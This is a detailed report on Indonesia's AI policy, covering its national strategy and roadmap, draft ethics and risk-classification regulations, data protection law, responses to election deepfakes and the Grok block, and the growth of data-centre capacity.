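# Indonesia's AI policy: national strategy, ethics rules, data centres and language models

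## The national strategy, the roadmap and Indonesia's position abroad

Indonesia has the largest economy in Southeast Asia and about 280 million people spread across an archipelago of more than 17,000 islands. Its government published a long-range artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in 2020, issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics in 2023, and has been drafting two presidential regulations on AI since 2025. Over the same years, companies have built data centres in the country and trained language models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Most of the AI that Indonesians use still comes from foreign firms, and much of the policy concerns how far the state can or should change that.

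### The policy bodies and their legal instruments

Responsibility for AI has moved from state technology and research agencies to the communications ministry. The Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology (BPPT) wrote the 2020 strategy. The National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN) then absorbed BPPT, and in 2022 it opened a research centre for AI and cybersecurity whose tasks included drafting AI rules, according to the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta in *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, called Kominfo until October 2024 and Komdigi since, now leads. Its deputy minister, Nezar Patria, has spoken for its AI policy both before and after the change of name.

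KORIKA, founded in August 2021, is an association of officials, companies, academics and community groups. It advises and coordinates alongside the ministries but cannot issue rules. Its chairman, Hammam Riza, headed BPPT when the agency wrote the strategy.

What each of these bodies can achieve depends on the legal instrument it uses. The highest instrument below the constitution is a law, which parliament and the president pass together. The president issues government regulations to carry out a law and, one level lower, presidential regulations (*Perpres*), which need no vote in parliament. These three are binding, and so is a ministerial regulation if a higher rule calls for it or it falls within the minister's own powers. A circular (*surat edaran*) is outside this hierarchy and only offers guidance.

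Komdigi's *Rencana Strategis Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital Tahun 2025-2029* (2025), the ministry's five-year plan, illustrates Indonesia's hierarchy of legislation. The plan is a ministerial regulation, and its preamble shows that it rests on a law of 2004, a government regulation of 2006 and a presidential regulation of 2025. Only laws and regional regulations may create criminal offences, so a presidential regulation on AI could impose duties on officials and companies but not prison sentences.

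### The 2020 strategy

BPPT launched the National Strategy for AI 2020–2045, known as Stranas KA, on 10 August 2020. The strategy runs to the centenary of independence in 2045, by which time the government wants Indonesia to be a rich country.

BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) sets out four focus areas and five priority sectors. The focus areas, which cover what the country has to build, are ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and research and industrial innovation. The priority sectors, where the results should appear, are health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. For 2020–2024 it contains 83 programmes in the focus areas and 58 in the sectors. Research and industrial innovation accounts for 38 of the 83 focus-area programmes, and ethics and policy accounts for nine.

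A further group of "quick wins", each taking a year at most, was meant to build confidence. They included tsunami prediction from seismic data, rice-harvest forecasts from satellite images, a Covid-19 chatbot and software to spot maskless people on public cameras. Passing a personal data protection law was also on the list.

The national strategy acknowledged that Indonesia had few AI experts or lecturers, scattered datasets, government bodies that would not share data with one another, a digital market full of imported technology, and talented people leaving for better pay abroad. The country had no regulation on AI ethics and no supervisory body.

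The strategy set ambitious goals for AI, which was to raise gross domestic product by 10.5% by 2030 and by 22.5% by 2045, and to put Indonesia among the world's top ten countries in mastery of the technology by 2030. BPPT criticised other countries' strategies for vague goals that made success hard to measure, and promised measurable ones. Yet the strategy's main indicator for infrastructure and data is the "number and quality" of the actors and objects named in that area's objectives. The programme tables assign institutions and years to each item but no budget. BPPT wanted the coordinating body to depend as little as possible on state money.

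The larger weakness of Stranas KA was that, as a policy document, it bound nobody. Its drafters knew this and planned to have the president enact it as a presidential regulation, which would commit every party to its targets. They scheduled this for the medium term because drafting could take more than a year. They also wanted an ethics commission under a 2019 science law. This would be an ad hoc panel from several disciplines with the power to investigate breaches of research codes and impose sanctions. In the meantime, BPPT itself was to audit AI technology.

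The regulation did not follow. In July 2023 the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta reported that it might come as early as the end of that year, with BRIN and KORIKA both working on it. In November 2023 the ministry was instead asking KORIKA to revise the strategy, because the 2020 text predated generative AI. VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before Election* quotes Riza, who hoped to finish before the 2024 general election and warned that otherwise "we will be late again". *National AI Strategy* (2025), the entry that Indonesia's contact point supplied to the OECD's policy database, still listed the 2020 text as the active strategy in December 2025.

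Some of the programme went ahead. Parliament passed the data protection law in 2022, KORIKA exists, and BRIN has its research centre. The embassy also noted state projects that used machine learning in agriculture and to anticipate forest fires. According to the OECD entry, the strategy has 186 programmes in all, and the government has evaluated it but not published the results. It is therefore hard to establish from outside how much else went ahead.

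Early criticism from civil society was mild. In *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia's Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, an article for the digital rights group SAFEnet, the researcher Unggul Sagena mostly describes the strategy and accepts its aims. Sagena's reservations were about the means of achieving them, because connectivity across the islands was incomplete, digital skills were short, and the many parties involved had no shared understanding of what AI was for. Sagena also pointed to red tape, which early in the pandemic had held spending on priority health care below 5% of the 87.6 trillion rupiah set aside. Sagena expected the presidential regulation "very soon". Without it, KORIKA had to coordinate ministries that had no duty to follow its lead.

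### The white paper of August 2025

Komdigi started a new document on top of Stranas KA rather than finishing the strategy's revision. It began with a study done with the British government, which the ministry presented as a foundation for the roadmap, according to VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report*. A task force of 443 people from government, universities, industry, civil society and the media then drafted a 179-page white paper. VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* reports Patria's count of 21 meetings in almost six weeks, some with 300 or more participants.

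The diagnosis repeats much of what BPPT found five years earlier. *How Indonesia aims to become a regional AI hub* (Reuters, 2025) quotes it as saying that Indonesia is "in the early stages of AI adoption" and lists the obstacles: too little talent, low research funding, uneven connectivity outside the big cities, misinformation and data leaks. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei and GoTo, Indonesia's largest technology company, contributed to the text.

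The remedies fall into three action plans, which Azhar describes in *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* (GovInsider). One covers the "ecosystem" of people (with a target of 100,000 trained a year), research, computing and data, and includes an open "sandbox" where developers can test systems in a controlled setting before release. Another sets priorities for use, and the third deals with finance, which the 2020 strategy had covered in least detail. *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs closes consultation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) records that the priority sectors have grown from five to ten and now include energy, finance, politics and security, and the arts. A list that long is little help to a ministry choosing between projects. The white paper does put public services first, with early detection of disease, adaptive teaching materials, government chatbots and traffic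 management all due in 2025–2027.

Accounts of the roadmap give different end dates, partly because they describe different documents. The white paper covers three periods: 2025–2027, 2028–2035 and 2035–2045. Indonesia's OECD entry for it, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), gives implementation priorities for 2025–2029. The regulation drafted from the white paper covers 2026–2029.

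| Document | Date | Legal force | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranas KA | August 2020 | None | 2020–2045 |
| Roadmap white paper | August 2025 | None (consultation text) | Horizons to 2045, with priorities for 2025–2029 |
| Draft roadmap regulation | Awaiting signature in June 2026 | Binding once signed | 2026–2029 |

The roadmap deliberately covers a shorter period of five years. Patria argued in September 2026 that "if we set a policy of up to 10 years", the government might not be able to change its rules quickly enough. *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (Antara News, 2026) reports his reasoning that nobody had foreseen how powerful generative AI would become. Stranas KA was out of date within three years of its launch, which supports his point.

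### What the draft roadmap regulation contains

The draft would make the roadmap binding on ministries and regional governments, which Stranas KA never was, but it would not create a new body of AI law. Ahmad Budiman, an analyst in parliament's research service, explains in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia* (2026) that the roadmap is meant to make officials apply existing laws consistently. These laws cover electronic transactions, personal data and copyright, and Budiman notes that copyright law does not settle who owns a work produced by an AI system. A companion draft deals with ethics and risk.

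According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing for the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, Article 9 of the draft creates a National AI Coordination Task Force under the communications minister, with members from other ministries, universities, industry associations and civil society. The task force is to monitor and evaluate the roadmap, keep agencies from issuing overlapping rules, propose ways around technical obstacles and align technical standards so that government bodies can exchange data safely.

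The main institutional doubt about the draft is whether such a task force can do this. The communications minister has no authority over the ministers of health or finance. At a hearing in May 2026, after an expert witness had called the task force too advisory, Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the parliamentary commission that oversees Komdigi, said that for one minister to coordinate so many ministries looked difficult from the start, according to parliament's news service (DPR RI, 2026). In *Consolidation Without Completion*, Noer and Putra (2026), both fellows of the Center for Digital Society (CfDS) at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, observe that several of the proposed provisions cover fields that other ministries already regulate. They conclude that a task force with many members is essential. The two views are compatible, because a forum is necessary but nothing in the published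 summaries of Article 9 lets the chair overrule a ministry that refuses to cooperate.

The draft also contains a "fast track" of uses meant to show results early. Fitrianggraeni and Putri list food price forecasts, hoax detection, and tuberculosis screening that combines several kinds of patient data. Reuters, in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026), reported that the draft also includes a more ambitious plan to use AI in President Prabowo Subianto's $15 billion free meals programme. Software would design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, predict demand and detect irregularities.

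These are real problems in that programme. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and in June 2026 its head lost the post and was under arrest. But hygiene monitoring works only if kitchens send in honest data and someone acts on warnings, and critics had faulted the programme's safety standards and emergency response. Noer and Putra worry about a related plan to let AI help decide which poor households receive cash transfers. They cite Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system averaged people's incomes over the year and sent false debt notices to welfare recipients whose working hours varied.

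The draft again raises the economic forecast, estimating that AI could lift GDP by 12%, or $366 billion, by 2030, compared with 10.5% in Stranas KA. A 12% gain worth $366 billion implies an economy of about $3 trillion, roughly twice the size of Indonesia's in 2024. In 2025 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI would contribute between 2.3% and 3.1% of GDP across Southeast Asian countries by 2027. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University in Jakarta, told Reuters that the government could use AI well with an organised roadmap, but that in execution "it's all rhetoric" so far.

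### The Sovereign AI Fund

The roadmap differs most from the 2020 strategy in its funding. The white paper proposed a Sovereign AI Fund, to be set up between 2027 and 2029 and run mainly by Danantara, the sovereign wealth fund that Prabowo created in February 2025. Reuters reported that Danantara controls more than $900 billion in assets, so it could in principle finance the AI fund, but the white paper gave no amount.

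The draft regulation keeps the idea. Danantara would lead with the investment ministry and add public-private partnerships and "blended" finance, in which public money takes on part of the risk to attract private investors. Investors would have to include plans for developing local talent in every strategic investment.

CfDS examined the proposed sovereign AI fund in October 2025 and found two faults, which its researcher Hosea Immanuel explained in a discussion recorded in Fisipol UGM's *Sovereign AI Fund and Regulatory Challenges* (2025). First, there was no legal framework for a sovereign fund devoted to AI and digital technology, which would leave the fund with weak legitimacy and governance. Second, the plan did not make clear where the money would come from, how the financing would work or what returns to expect. A signed regulation would partly address the legal objection. The financial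 objection still stood in May 2026, when Laksono complained that the roadmap's funding was unclear.

The choice of manager poses a further difficulty. The white paper's first phase would fund fundamental research, public-sector pilots, and data and computing infrastructure, much of which earns little or nothing for years. Danantara's investment unit is meant to maximise returns on the dividends of state companies, according to The Star's *Indonesia issues presidential decree for Danantara development fund* (2026). That decree gave Danantara a separate arm for development investment, which may suit early AI spending better.

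### Indonesia's position abroad

Indonesia tends to join international statements on AI, whoever sponsors them. It agreed with the rest of the G20 at Osaka in June 2019 to AI principles covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. BPPT built these into Stranas KA, to be read together with Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI in November 2023, and the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, in February 2025. It became a full member of BRICS, the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in January 2025. That July, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Indonesia has also been a candidate for OECD membership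 since 2024.

In Southeast Asia, the reference text is the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, voluntary guidance that ministers of the regional bloc endorsed in 2024. Noer and Putra find its influence in the draft ethics regulation's principles, such as inclusivity, human-centredness and safety.

Noer and Putra call Indonesia's approach to AI regulation a "middle path", which describes the drafts fairly. The drafts sort AI systems by risk, an idea borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, but rely on self-assessment and voluntary compliance where the EU has extensive enforcement. The reasons Noer and Putra give for this approach are mostly about capacity. Indonesian regulators are still learning to oversee AI, infrastructure is concentrated in the cities, and the country depends on foreign AI tools and cloud services that national law only partly reaches. A strict regime would be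 unenforceable, so Indonesia has chosen the middle path at least partly out of necessity.

The phrase describes Indonesia's diplomacy less well. Indonesia signed both the Western-led texts and the BRICS one, which is closer to keeping its options open and fits the "free and active" doctrine that has guided its foreign policy since 1948. None of these statements binds its signatories, so signing them requires little of Indonesia and does not show which commitments Jakarta would put first if they conflicted. Two and a half years after the Bletchley signature, for example, Laksono was objecting that AI safety was still not a main pillar of the national roadmap.

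The same openness extends to companies. Huawei helped with the white paper, and Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the draft regulation, Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst who wrote parts of it, told Reuters. Indonesia gains expertise from both American and Chinese suppliers, but the roadmap is supposed to make the country less dependent on such firms. At the May hearing, Laksono asked whether the plan would make Indonesia a player in AI or only an "orderly" user of other countries' systems.

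## Ethics codes, binding rules and the response to deepfakes

Indonesia has so far governed AI with ethics codes, which carry no penalties, and with general laws on personal data and electronic transactions, which do carry penalties. The draft presidential regulation on AI ethics would add duties specific to AI but no penalties.

### Circular 9/2023

Budi Arie Setiadi, then communications minister, signed the circular on 19 December 2023. It addresses companies that do AI programming and "electronic system operators", the legal term for anyone who runs an online service, whether a private firm or a government body.

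The circular lists nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development, and intellectual property. The text, reprinted by InfoKomputer, describes each in a sentence or two, and few of the descriptions are specific enough for an engineer to know what to change. Under transparency, for instance, operators "can" tell users entitled to the information how they handle data when building a system. The entries on personal data and intellectual property refer to existing law.

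The circular's separate list of seven responsibilities is more concrete. Operators should prevent racism and other harm, plan for risks and crises, share information about their systems that could prevent damage, and protect the public, especially in their use of data. They should also make sure that AI does not set policy or make decisions on matters touching on humanity (*kemanusiaan*). This last requirement is the strictest in the circular but also the vaguest, because the circular does not define the term. Depending on how broadly it is read, it could stop a hospital or welfare office from leaving any decision to software, or it could rule out very little.

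Breaking the circular has no legal consequence of its own. Budi described it as guidance and pointed out that AI remained subject to the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law) and the PDP Law, so an operator who breaks either law can still be penalised. Nandini, of Komdigi's legal bureau, explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial* that the ministry chose a circular because it could issue one quickly to fill a gap while it prepared binding rules. That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but almost three years after Budi promised binding rules "in the near future", the circular was still the ministry's only general text on AI ethics.

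### The financial regulator's codes

OJK, which supervises banks and fintech firms, published a code of ethics for AI in fintech in November 2023, a month before the ministry acted. Four industry associations published it jointly with OJK: AFTECH for the whole sector, AFPI for online lenders, AFSI for Islamic fintech and ALUDI for crowdfunding. The code's four principles are that AI should be beneficial, fair and accountable, transparent and explicable, and robust and secure, all in keeping with Pancasila.

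The code is voluntary, but the associations give it some force. Online lenders must belong to AFPI to operate, so AFPI has leverage over its members that Komdigi lacks over the recipients of its circular.

In April 2025 OJK added guidance on AI governance for banks, covering systems from design to monitoring after launch. This guidance is also non-binding, but OJK has binding regulations on banks' information technology and risk management, and it inspects banks regularly. A supervisor who finds a badly governed model can therefore treat it as a risk management failure without a separate AI rule.

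### The rules that bind

The PDP Law of 2022 does the most to limit automated decisions. Its Article 10 lets people object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal consequences or affects them significantly. Under Article 34, an organisation must assess the impact of high-risk processing, which includes making automated decisions of this kind, systematically scoring people, using new technology, and processing "specific" data such as health, biometric, children's and personal financial records. Article 57 provides for warnings, suspension of processing, deletion of data and fines of up to 2% of annual revenue.

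The word "solely" narrows the right to object, and the law leaves it to a later government regulation to set the procedure for objecting. Enforcement is a bigger gap, because the law requires the president to set up a supervisory agency, but none existed when the two-year transition ended in October 2024 or a year later. Komdigi has supervised the law in the meantime, but it is a poor substitute for an independent agency because it also promotes the digital industry and runs online services of its own.

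Two ministerial regulations deal with AI directly. Komdigi Regulation 15/2025 requires AI programming firms to keep an internal ethics policy and file annual reports, which makes part of the circular binding for one line of business. Trade Regulation 19/2026 introduces labelling for AI in online commerce. Both are narrow. Regulation 15/2025, for example, may not cover a bank or hospital that builds a model for its own use.

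### The draft ethics regulation

The draft dated 27 January 2026 keeps the circular's nine values and specifies in more detail who must follow them. Makarim's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists end users, ministries and agencies, and "sector actors", meaning the data providers, developers, providers and operators of AI systems. Parent companies and industry associations are also covered. The definition of ministries and agencies includes legislative and judicial institutions, against which a presidential regulation would be hard to enforce.

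Articles 6 and 7 sort AI into three risk classes.

| Class | Test | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public places without a legal basis; social scoring that decides access to services | Prohibited |
| High | Uses specific personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, essential services, work, health, education, law enforcement or access to finance | Support for medical diagnosis; creditworthiness checks | Stricter requirements and supervision, including an impact assessment under the PDP Law |
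| Low | Little or no threat to rights or public safety | Government information chatbots; product recommendations in online shops | Basic safeguards |

The prohibited and high-risk classes both have loose boundaries. Face recognition in the street is unacceptable only "without a legal basis", so a law authorising police to use it would take it out of the prohibited class. The high-risk class will be hard to supervise closely because it includes any system that uses children's or financial data, which puts a school's homework app in the same class as a diagnostic tool.

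Article 9 requires ministries, agencies and sector actors to monitor how they apply the ethics rules. An analysis published by Mondaq describes four ways to do this: self-assessment, incident reports, regular reports by sector ministries, and an integrated monitoring system, which the draft does not describe in technical detail. In self-assessment, a company examines its own handling of bias, accountability, privacy and social risk. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, working from a 2025 version, describe questionnaires that firms would have to file periodically with ministries. Such answers are of little use unless somebody can check them. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Information and Communication Technology Institute, said in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026) that Indonesia still has to strengthen technical standards and AI audits, among other things.

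Incident reports would let the public bring a problem to the authorities, who could pass it to the company concerned. Komdigi has been drafting a more detailed rule on these reports. Ramzy M. (2026) examines the draft for SAFEnet and allied groups in *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA*. The draft lets a "user" complain to a director general at the ministry or directly to the operator, with proof of identity, a description and supporting evidence. But a user is someone who operates an AI system through its interface, so people affected by a system they don't use would have no clear right to report. The groups want to extend the right to anyone affected, and propose that operators keep logs for at least five years and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

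The same paper cites a media-monitoring project that has recorded 123 incidents with apparent AI involvement since 2022, affecting 162 people. Because the count relies on news coverage, it will miss most cases that journalists never heard about. This is a fair argument for a proper reporting system.

Article 10 exempts sensitive defence and security matters from monitoring and evaluation, along with non-commercial testing, development and research. The exemption goes no further, so on paper the ethical values would still apply to a military system, though nobody would have to report on it. Article 11 gives ministries and sector actors two years to prepare. Article 12 provides for cooperation with universities, civil society and the media, and Article 13 allows the ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum.

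The draft has no sanctions of its own. Makarim expects it to be enforced through the copyright, ITE and PDP laws, as the circular already is.

In an August speech, deputy minister Patria described more demanding rules, with risk assessments from the design stage, algorithms that outsiders can audit, and labels on AI-generated content (Kurniawan, 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*). Patria was most concerned about AI agents that carry out transactions themselves, because by the time anyone notices a mistake, its consequences have "already happened". Either the text has grown since January, or Patria was describing rules that ministries would write later.

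### A credit-scoring model under each layer

Suppose an online lender trains a model on applicants' income, bank records and repayment history, and uses it to refuse small loans without human review.

Under the circular, the lender should protect the data and avoid discrimination, but it is unclear whether the principle of humanity applies to refusing a loan. The fintech code is more useful because a lender that follows it should be able to explain the refusal and be accountable for it. Neither text carries a fine, but OJK licenses the lender and can act under its binding consumer-protection rules if the lender treats borrowers unfairly.

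The PDP Law is the first layer with real penalties. The lender has to carry out an impact assessment because its model scores people and uses financial data. A lender with annual revenue of 500 billion rupiah could be fined up to 10 billion for skipping it. The rejected applicant may also object, because no human took part in the decision. But the lender can easily get around this by having an employee approve the model's refusals in batches, since the decision is then arguably no longer "solely" automated.

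If a lender bought its credit-scoring model from a software company, Komdigi Regulation 15/2025 would apply to that company. It would apply to the lender only if the lender counts as an AI programming firm. A labelling rule for online commerce has little to do with credit scoring.

The draft ethics regulation would put the model in the high-risk class, for which it lists creditworthiness as an example. The lender would then assess itself for bias and respond to complaints that the authorities pass on. The applicant would mainly gain somewhere to complain. SAFEnet's proposals would add a review by a person with the authority to overturn the refusal, a written answer within 14 days, and an explanation of the main factors behind the decision. Requiring a reviewer with that authority would close the loophole of using an employee who only clicks "approve".

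### The timetable

Komdigi planned to have both presidential regulations ready in September 2025, then postponed them to early 2026. By late June 2026 it had sent the drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). On 28 July Patria announced that the ministries had finished their review and that the drafts needed only the president's approval (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*).

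At the end of October, Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reported that the government was still drafting the roadmap and the ethics guidelines, and relying on the ITE and PDP laws in the meantime. On 17 November, Dave Laksono told parliament's legislation body that Indonesia still had no AI regulation, which implies that Prabowo had signed neither draft.

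Laksono was there to propose an AI bill. Commission I, the committee that oversees Komdigi, wants it on the 2027 national legislation programme, which lists the bills parliament intends to take up. According to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026), on the news site Merdeka, the legislation body's chairman, Bob Hasan, said the bill can go on the short-term list if the academic paper that must accompany it is ready. Otherwise it goes on the medium-term list. Commission I is also still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, so an AI law in 2027 looks unlikely.

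### Light rules or a law

Patria favours light rules, arguing that the government should map the technology first so that regulation does not become "overly burdensome". In VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (September 2025), Hammam Riza of KORIKA similarly urged the government to make fuller use of existing rules before creating new sanctions. Limited capacity is another reason for light rules. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, said in Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) that the ministry was "not in a position to regulate the entire sector". It would set a broad framework and leave each sector to write its own rules. This is sensible for finance, because OJK knows how lenders work and already inspects them. Sectors without such a strong regulator may wait a long time for any rules.

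Riza's argument also depends on existing rules working, but the most relevant one went years without its supervisory agency. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive orders and decrees alone are "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology this consequential. A law could create criminal offences and also establish rights that later presidents could not remove by decree, and parliament would debate the choices openly.

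Laksono argued that Indonesia has fallen behind its neighbours, naming Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore is an odd example because it has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks, although it banned digitally faked videos of election candidates in 2024. Vietnam, which passed a general AI law in December 2025, would have been a better example.

Both camps want a comprehensive law, but they disagree about how long Indonesia can wait for it. Patria plans such a law after the presidential regulation takes effect.

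### Deepfakes

The general election of 14 February 2024 came eight weeks after Budi signed the circular. In January Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a deepfake video of Suharto, the authoritarian president who died in 2008, urging people to vote for Golkar's candidates. It drew about 4.7 million views on X alone before the vote. Golkar backed Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law, who used a chubby-cheeked cartoon of himself made with the image generator Midjourney in his campaign. One of the campaign's advertisements used AI-generated children, which avoided the rules against using real ones. A fake recording of a party leader scolding Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's two rivals, also circulated.

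This evidence doesn't show how many votes AI changed. Golkar's share rose from 12.3% in 2019 to 15.3%, and Prabowo won in one round with 58.6%, but he also had the popular outgoing president's son as his running mate. View counts measure only reach, and most Indonesians who watched the Suharto deepfake knew he was dead. The cartoon may well have mattered more than the deepfakes. It didn't deceive anyone about what it was, but it softened the image of Prabowo, a former general accused of human rights abuses.

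The authorities had few suitable powers. The 2017 election law had no clause on synthetic media, the circular had no penalties, and neither the Suharto video nor the cartoon led to a sanction. The ITE Law was the law most likely to apply to the faked recording, because its Article 35 prohibits manipulating electronic information so that it passes for authentic, with a maximum sentence of 12 years in prison. Police used that article in January 2025, when they arrested a man in Lampung over fake videos in which Prabowo appeared to offer aid money. The article suits this kind of fraud, which involves a plain lie and a victim who has paid, but it is much harder to apply to a video of a dead president that a party published openly.

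The Constitutional Court closed part of the gap on 2 January 2025. A lawyer had challenged the election law's reference to a candidate's "self-image" in campaigning. The court ruled that photographs and pictures of candidates must be original and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. It did not define "excessive", so election officials will have to decide whether retouching such as skin smoothing is allowed. Because the ruling concerns the image that candidates present of themselves, it would apply to a heavily altered campaign portrait and perhaps to the cartoon, but not to fake audio of an opponent.

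The government acted fastest over sexual images. On 10 January 2026 Komdigi temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot built into X, after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok. The ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires private operators to keep prohibited content off their systems or lose access to Indonesian users. It restored Grok on 1 February, after X had set out its safeguards in writing, but kept the option of blocking it again. Komdigi had used its powers over operators similarly in 2025 against World App, which paid people for scans of their eyes.

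Blocking a service cuts off all its users and gives the women in the pictures no remedy. But it got a commitment from a foreign company within about three weeks, which no ethics code had done. The draft ethics regulation dates from the middle of the block, but the examples that lawyers have published from it do not include image generators. The planned complaints procedure would also do little for these women, because a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered is not a "user" of the system that altered it.

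## Data centres and AI computing capacity

Indonesia had about 580 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity operating in 2026, most of it around Jakarta and most of it foreign-owned. The government wants more than 3,000 MW by 2030. Private companies do nearly all the building, so the government influences development mainly through rules on where data must stay, tax breaks, permits and electricity prices.

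### Why companies build in Indonesia

Domestic demand is the simplest reason to build data centres in Indonesia. Alfianto (2026), in *Kapasitas Data Center RI Diproyeksi Tembus 3 GW pada 2030*, cites an industry estimate that the digital economy reached $119 billion in 2026, up 16% in a year, and that 105 million Indonesians use generative AI. Online shops, banks and video services run faster when their servers are close to their users.

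Data-location rules explain less of the boom. A 2012 regulation required online operators that provide public services to keep a data centre in the country, and officials could interpret "public services" broadly. Government Regulation 71/2019 replaced it with a looser rule. Public bodies must still store and process their data in Indonesia unless the technology they need is unavailable there, which guarantees some local demand. Private operators, such as online shops, may use servers abroad, for instance in Singapore, if Indonesian regulators and police can access the data. Banks face stricter rules from their own regulators.

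Singapore then pushed investment towards its neighbours when it stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 to assess their environmental impact. The Star's *South-East Asia emerges as global data centre hot spot* (2024) reports that Malaysia received most of the new investment entering the region in that period. Batam, an Indonesian island 40 minutes from Singapore by ferry, received a smaller share.

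Indonesia also offers tax holidays, import duty exemptions and simpler permits, with the most generous terms in its special economic zones. Since 2025, a 15% global minimum tax has made the tax holidays less valuable to the largest multinationals. Conditions are harder outside the zones. The head of the industry association IDPRO complained of taxes and duties of up to 23% on equipment and waits of six to nine months for permits from several ministries, according to Expat Life Indonesia's *Indonesia's Data Center Capacity Projected to Reach 2.7 GW by 2030*. By contrast, Malaysia and Thailand each have a single licensing office.

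### Megawatts, cloud servers and AI clusters

Operators measure a data centre by its IT load, the electrical power its servers can draw at once. Power is also the resource developers find hardest to get. Counting buildings is misleading because a bank's server room and a 500 MW campus each count as one. Published counts also vary. Antara News reported 180 data centres in April 2025, while the property firm Cushman & Wakefield counted 58 that year.

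Data centres with the same power capacity can house very different machines. A rack of ordinary cloud servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts and can be cooled by air. Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips draw more than 100 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling. The chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so they must be close together and connected by very fast links, whereas a cloud provider can spread websites and databases over many buildings. Training can take place far from users, but answering their questions, known as inference, works better nearby.

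AI capacity is also far more expensive. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that Oracle's 72 MW AI data centre on Batam cost $2.7 billion, or about $37 million per megawatt, including chips. The Singaporean developer Digital Edge (2026) plans to spend $4.5 billion on 500 MW in Bekasi, east of Jakarta, or $9 million per megawatt, but developers like it usually leave tenants to supply the servers. Lempp (2026), in *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity*, reports that Indonesia's senior economy minister expected to add 720 MW for about $720 million. That is about $1 million per megawatt, which looks far too low compared with either project.

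### How much capacity exists

Nobody keeps a single agreed count of Indonesia's data centres. VOI's *Komdigi Welcomes EDGNEX's Investment In Data Center Development* reports Komdigi's figures. APSN (2026) and *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026) report figures from Cushman & Wakefield. The state electricity company, PLN, gave its own count in September 2026, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *人工智能带动用电需求 印尼数据中心2034年预计需电25297兆瓦* (2026).

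| Date | Operating | Under construction | Planned | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 180 MW | – | – | Komdigi |
| 2024 | 278 MW | – | – | Cushman & Wakefield |
| June 2025 | 290 MW | – | – | Komdigi |
| 2025 | 321 MW | 186 MW | 901 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |
| 2025 | about 500 MW | – | – | IDPRO |
| Mid-2026 | – | 395 MW (Jakarta only) | 1,304 MW (Jakarta only) | Cushman & Wakefield |
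| September 2026 | about 580 MW | – | – | PLN |

The research firm Mordor Intelligence's estimate of live capacity, reported in w.media's *Indonesia expects 1GW data center shortfall by 2030* (2026), is far above this range at 1,440 MW. PLN's electricity sales make that hard to believe. Suro's *PLN Perkuat Infrastruktur Listrik untuk Data Center* (2026) reports sales of 2,378 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to the company's 159 data centre customers. If that is a full year's use, they drew 271 MW on average, including cooling. If it covers only January to August, the average was about 410 MW. Batam has a separate grid and is probably missing from the total, but it is too small to account for the difference.

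The government has set two annual targets that the industry could not meet. Komdigi projected 900 MW by the end of 2025, based on land that developers had cleared but that had no substations, buildings or servers. The highest count in the table for that year is 500 MW. Noer and Putra then reported a target of 1.65 GW by the end of 2026, up from 600 MW. In an article dated 5 December, Alfianto still put capacity at about 580 MW. Reaching the target would require adding more than 1,000 MW in under four weeks, so Indonesia will miss it by roughly two thirds.

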